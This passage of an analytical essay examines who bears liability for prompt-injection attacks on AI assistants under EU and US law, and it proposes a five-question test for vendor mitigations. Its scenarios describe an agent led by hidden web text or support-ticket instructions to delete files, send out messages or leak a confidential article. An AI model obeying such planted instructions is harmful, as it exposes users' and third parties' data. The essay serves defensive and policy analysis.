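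The directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. Anthropic tells users of its browser extension that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, but that statement couldn't remove a claim the directive gives them. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either. As long as a manufacturer can still update its software, it generally remains liable for defects that the software develops after release.

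A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by neglecting to install an update. A vendor might argue that Ana was at fault because she approved the action or left a protective mode off. OpenAI would struggle to blame her for leaving Lockdown Mode off, because it told most users that they don't need it. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. This is a reason to hesitate before calling Ana's approval negligent, although a common mistake can still be negligent.

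The directive's main weakness against prompt injection is that it covers few kinds of damage: death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover data leaks, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. If hidden text makes an agent delete Ana's family photos and she has no backup, she may have a claim, but if it sends her bank messages to a stranger, she would have to rely on other rules, such as data protection law. Her employer can't claim at all, because the directive compensates only natural persons. The directive has the clearest rules against shifting liability through warnings and contracts, but it mostly doesn't cover data theft, the harm researchers demonstrate most often.

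A manufacturer is responsible for another company's component, such as a connector, if it authorised the connection or presents the component as part of its own product. Making a connection technically possible doesn't by itself count as consent. A plugin that OpenAI has reviewed and listed in its directory might meet this condition, but a custom connector that an employer adds itself probably wouldn't.

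No court has yet applied the directive to prompt injection, and much would depend on how much safety people may expect from software whose makers say they can't rule the attack out. A vendor could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect resistance. Ana could reply that she expected only that a stranger's web page would have no way to send out her mail, not that the model would never obey hostile text. She would have the better argument if the vendor could have closed that channel at little cost. But showing that a safer product existed wouldn't be enough, because that alone doesn't make a product defective under the directive.

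### Secure defaults under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements that apply even if no one has been harmed. Manufacturers must supply products in a "secure by default configuration", limit the ways attackers can reach them, and repair vulnerabilities without delay. A business customer can agree to a different default only for a tailor-made product. An ordinary workplace subscription with adjustable settings doesn't look tailor-made, so an administrator probably can't waive the requirement by accepting the standard terms. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

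Most of the act will apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then must meet its security requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities has applied since 11 September 2026 and also covers these older products (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

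The act covers only some online services. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that it covers installed apps and browser extensions, but generally not web applications used only through a browser. The manufacturer's own server software can count as part of an installed product if one of the product's functions needs it. An assistant's desktop app and browser extension are probably covered, along with their servers, but the same assistant in a browser tab may not be. Ana could read the same hostile page in either version. Since both may run on the same servers, the act could still improve the web version even if it doesn't cover it.

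A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) stated that the act "does not provide for the transfer of cybersecurity risk or responsibility to users". The Commission accepted that some risk always remains but wrote that user information can't compensate for poor design. It listed limiting a product's functions among the acceptable measures, which suggests that a vendor could meet part of its duty by removing a channel. If no measure deals with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or purpose, and cost alone does not justify leaving the risk in place.

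The Commission published the final version of its Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) guidance on 27 July 2026. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a company still can't show that it has dealt with a risk just by citing cost, commercial strategy or its own tolerance for risk. The security firm adds that a vague disclaimer isn't enough either. In its example, a note telling customers to use a device only on trusted networks can't replace a login on the device's controls. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to refer to it.

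Manufacturers have argued for a narrower duty. *Feedback on CRA risk assessment guidance* (2025), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asked the Commission to exclude uses that a manufacturer prohibits, even if it can foresee them. The request has some merit, since a manufacturer can't stop every misuse. For browsing agents, though, it would let a vendor prohibit use with sensitive accounts in the small print and still sell the product for everyday work. Anthropic's safety advice already conflicts in this way with its promotion of the browser extension. According to SCHUTZWERK, a manufacturer can design for a protected environment as long as that environment is real and documented.

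Nobody has tested how the act applies to prompt injection. It bars products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities", which on a broad reading would rule out any assistant that reads outside text. Regulators seem unlikely to read it that broadly, and might count only specific flaws, such as the link format that Microsoft overlooked in the EchoLeak case. The model's general tendency to follow hostile text would then fall under the looser requirement of an appropriate level of security.

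It is equally unclear which defaults count as secure. OpenAI turns apps on by default for Business workspaces, but an employee still has to sign in to a service before ChatGPT can reach their data there. A regulator could consider that sign-in sufficient or object that it doesn't protect the employee once the service is connected.

The reporting duty will probably produce little information about prompt injection for now. SCHUTZWERK, citing Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, says that publishing an attack doesn't make a vulnerability "actively exploited" unless someone has observed its use. Most published prompt injections are researchers' demonstrations, so vendors wouldn't have to report them as actively exploited vulnerabilities.

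### Warnings and safer designs in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised it in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which courts can choose to follow. Section 2, as quoted in an NYU Law course outline (2014), recognises three kinds of defect: a manufacturing error, a defective design, and inadequate instructions or warnings.

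FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Under the Institute's official comments, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk should do so instead of issuing a warning that leaves much of the risk in place, since people may not see the warning or pay attention to it. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

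Someone suing over prompt injection would therefore need to identify a safer design, and vendors have already built several. GitHub's assistant works without images, and ChatGPT can answer from stored pages in Lockdown Mode. The vendor would reply that users lose too much with such a design. That argument would be weak for images in a programming assistant but much stronger for live web pages, which many people need.

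States differ on who has to prove that a feasible alternative existed. Steenson (1998) notes in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* that Minnesota plaintiffs don't have to prove this as part of their initial case.

The law on warnings is less settled. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the Restatement, call failure to warn "a doctrine in distress" because a plaintiff can get to a jury with little more than rhetoric. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they would require the plaintiff to propose a reasonable alternative warning. Under that rule, a plaintiff in a prompt injection case who complained about the wording of a warning might lose, because experiments suggest that no general warning would enable most people to spot hidden text. But the same evidence would support a claim that the vendor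 should have changed the design.

The Restatement is also a poor fit for the theft of private messages, because it concerns harm to persons or property. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and no court appears to have applied section 2 to prompt injection.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) goes further than the Restatement, but its guidance is voluntary. In its 2023 secure-by-design principles, published with partner agencies, CISA asks software manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes and to deliver products that are already secure, with basic protections at no extra charge. Many manufacturers publish "hardening guides", which list the settings a customer should change to make a product safe. CISA would prefer "loosening guides", which start from safe settings and explain in plain language the risks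 of relaxing each one. CISA wrote this before browsing agents were common products, but an administrator deciding about a connector needs a loosening guide.

### Five questions about a measure

These arguments and standards suggest five questions to ask about any measure that leaves some of the risk with users or administrators.

1. Does the measure lower the chance or the size of the harm?
2. Does the party that takes on the risk know about it?
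3. Can that party detect or prevent the attack?
4. Is the safer choice affordable in lost function?
5. Does the vendor keep a duty to monitor the product, repair it and answer for what remains?

Only the answer to question 1 decides whether a measure is mitigation. A vendor that explains a risk perfectly and promises to pay for all losses has behaved well, but it hasn't reduced the harm if attacks succeed as often and do as much damage as before. Questions 2 to 4 concern whether it is reasonable to leave the remaining risk with somebody else. They should be considered together, because knowing about a danger helps little if the only way to avoid it is to stop using email at work.

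Question 5 is about incentives as well as compensation. If the vendor pays nothing when an attack succeeds, its main reasons to keep looking for new channels are reputation and conscience. The duty also has to cover features the vendor adds later, because a customer who accepted a mail connector that could save drafts hasn't agreed to let it forward messages.

The five questions aren't equally important, so a measure can't pass just by getting three favourable answers. If it fails question 1, good answers to the other four can't make up for that. Question 3 hardly matters when the vendor has removed the danger and the user has nothing to do.

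| Measure | 1. Lowers harm? | 2. Party knows? | 3. Can detect or prevent? | 4. Safer choice affordable? | 5. Vendor's duty remains? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed channel, such as images in Copilot Chat | Yes, for every user | Not needed for this channel | Not needed for this channel | Usually | Yes, if the vendor also looks for other channels | Mitigation |
| Optional restricted mode, such as Lockdown Mode | Yes, for those who turn it on | Often not, if they have never heard of it | Can prevent many leaks by turning it on, but can't easily detect one | For some; others need live pages and agents | Should cover people who leave it off too | Mitigation for those who use it; transfer for the rest |
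| Connector off by default | Yes, until someone switches it on | Depends on what the vendor explains at the switch | Can prevent by leaving it off; little control afterwards | Yes, for those who don't need it | Should cover the connector after it is on | Mitigation while it stays off |
| General browsing warning | Very little | Only those who notice and understand it | Can keep accounts out of reach, but can't spot most attacks | Yes for a separate profile, no for avoiding all strangers' text | Not if the vendor treats the warning as the end of its duty | Mostly transfer |
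| Frequent approval prompt | Somewhat | Knows the action, often not the danger | Sometimes, if the prompt shows the consequence | Refusing is easy; reading every prompt isn't | Not if the vendor treats each click as informed consent | Weak mitigation, with much of the blame transferred |

A different design would change some of these results. If a browsing agent opened in a fresh profile and asked the user to choose each account it could reach, the useful part of the warning would become a default, protecting even people who had never read a safety page. An approval prompt works better if it appears rarely and states the consequence of approving.

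OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode is harder to judge because its effect on people who don't use it depends on how OpenAI describes the ordinary product. If OpenAI tells most users that they don't need the mode, it is advising them about their risk and should be accountable for that advice. It could support the advice by publishing how often attacks succeed with the mode off. If it instead blamed a user harmed by an attack for leaving the mode off, it would be using an optional protection to shift the loss to that user.

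Removing a feature has drawbacks that its row doesn't show. It takes away a choice, and a vendor that removed every risky feature would pass the test but have a product that few people wanted. The test is for comparing ways of handling risk and can't be used to decide how much risk a product should carry.

### An administrator who accepts the risk

Suppose a company's administrator wants an assistant to answer customer support tickets overnight. The vendor shares its test results and explains that the model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in tickets, and could then send a customer a confidential article. It also offers to leave the connector to internal articles off, limit it to public articles, or hold each reply until a person approves it. The administrator understands all this but switches everything on without restrictions to save the cost of a night shift. Some months later, instructions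 hidden in a customer's ticket cause the assistant to reply with an article about another client's security problems.

There is a good case for leaving this loss with the company, which knew what its articles contained, had workable alternatives, and kept the savings. If the vendor had to pay regardless, it would probably raise its prices, and companies that had restricted the connector would help cover the losses of those that hadn't. Customers would also have less reason to choose the safer configuration.

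Under US law, a prescription drug manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risk. An administrator has a similar position between the vendor and the employees. But a doctor has medical training and can consult clinical trials, while an administrator may have only a few test results from the vendor.

Those results can leave much uncertainty. Suppose the company receives 20,000 tickets a month and one in 2,000, or ten a month, contains hostile instructions. Anthropic's test with no successes in 720 attempts had an upper bound on the attack success rate of 0.4% or 4%, depending on how independent the attempts were. At 0.4%, the company would suffer a leak about every 25 months, and at 4%, about every 2.5 months. An administrator who hears only the lower figure hasn't received full disclosure, even if the vendor reported every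 test accurately.

A disclosure also goes out of date if the vendor learns of a new attack that works much more often, because the administrator's earlier decision was based on a lower risk. The vendor should tell its customers promptly and, if the danger is serious, switch off unattended replies until they have decided again. This would interrupt some companies' work, but the vendor may be the only one that knows the risk has increased.

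A stranger now has information about the other client's security problems, and that client never agreed to the risk. The administrator's consent can settle whether the company or the vendor pays, but it can't take away the client's rights. The company may have to compensate the client under their contract, and under data protection law if the article contained personal data. An administrator should therefore apply a stricter standard when accepting a risk for other people than when risking only the company's own plans.

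European law gives the company only limited help here. The company can't claim under the Product Liability Directive. The Cyber Resilience Act, where it applies, would require a secure default, but the administrator changed the default. The act also requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable use, and a vendor that supplies a switch can foresee that customers will use it, so the vendor would have to assess the connector's security with the switch both on and off.

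The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party could control. The company should be responsible for giving the assistant confidential articles and letting it reply without supervision. The vendor should be responsible if a restriction it advertised failed, or if it withheld test results, added a new action without asking, or learned of a better attack and didn't disclose it. If none of these happened and the attack succeeded at about the rate the vendor had disclosed, the company should bear its own loss.

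This makes the transfer of risk legitimate, but the disclosure didn't mitigate anything because the administrator changed nothing in response. If the same explanation had led the company to limit the assistant to public articles, the ticket couldn't have been used to extract anything confidential. Even full disclosure counts as mitigation only when the administrator acts on it.

The conclusion also depends on the administrator having a safer configuration to choose. OpenAI offers Enterprise customers parameter constraints, which can restrict whom ChatGPT emails. A twelve-person firm on a cheaper plan might receive the same explanation but lack that control and have nobody on staff who could interpret the test results. Its only safe option might be to give up the connector. If the vendor could offer the restriction on every plan at little cost, it shouldn't treat the firm's acceptance as a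 free choice and should keep a larger share of the loss.
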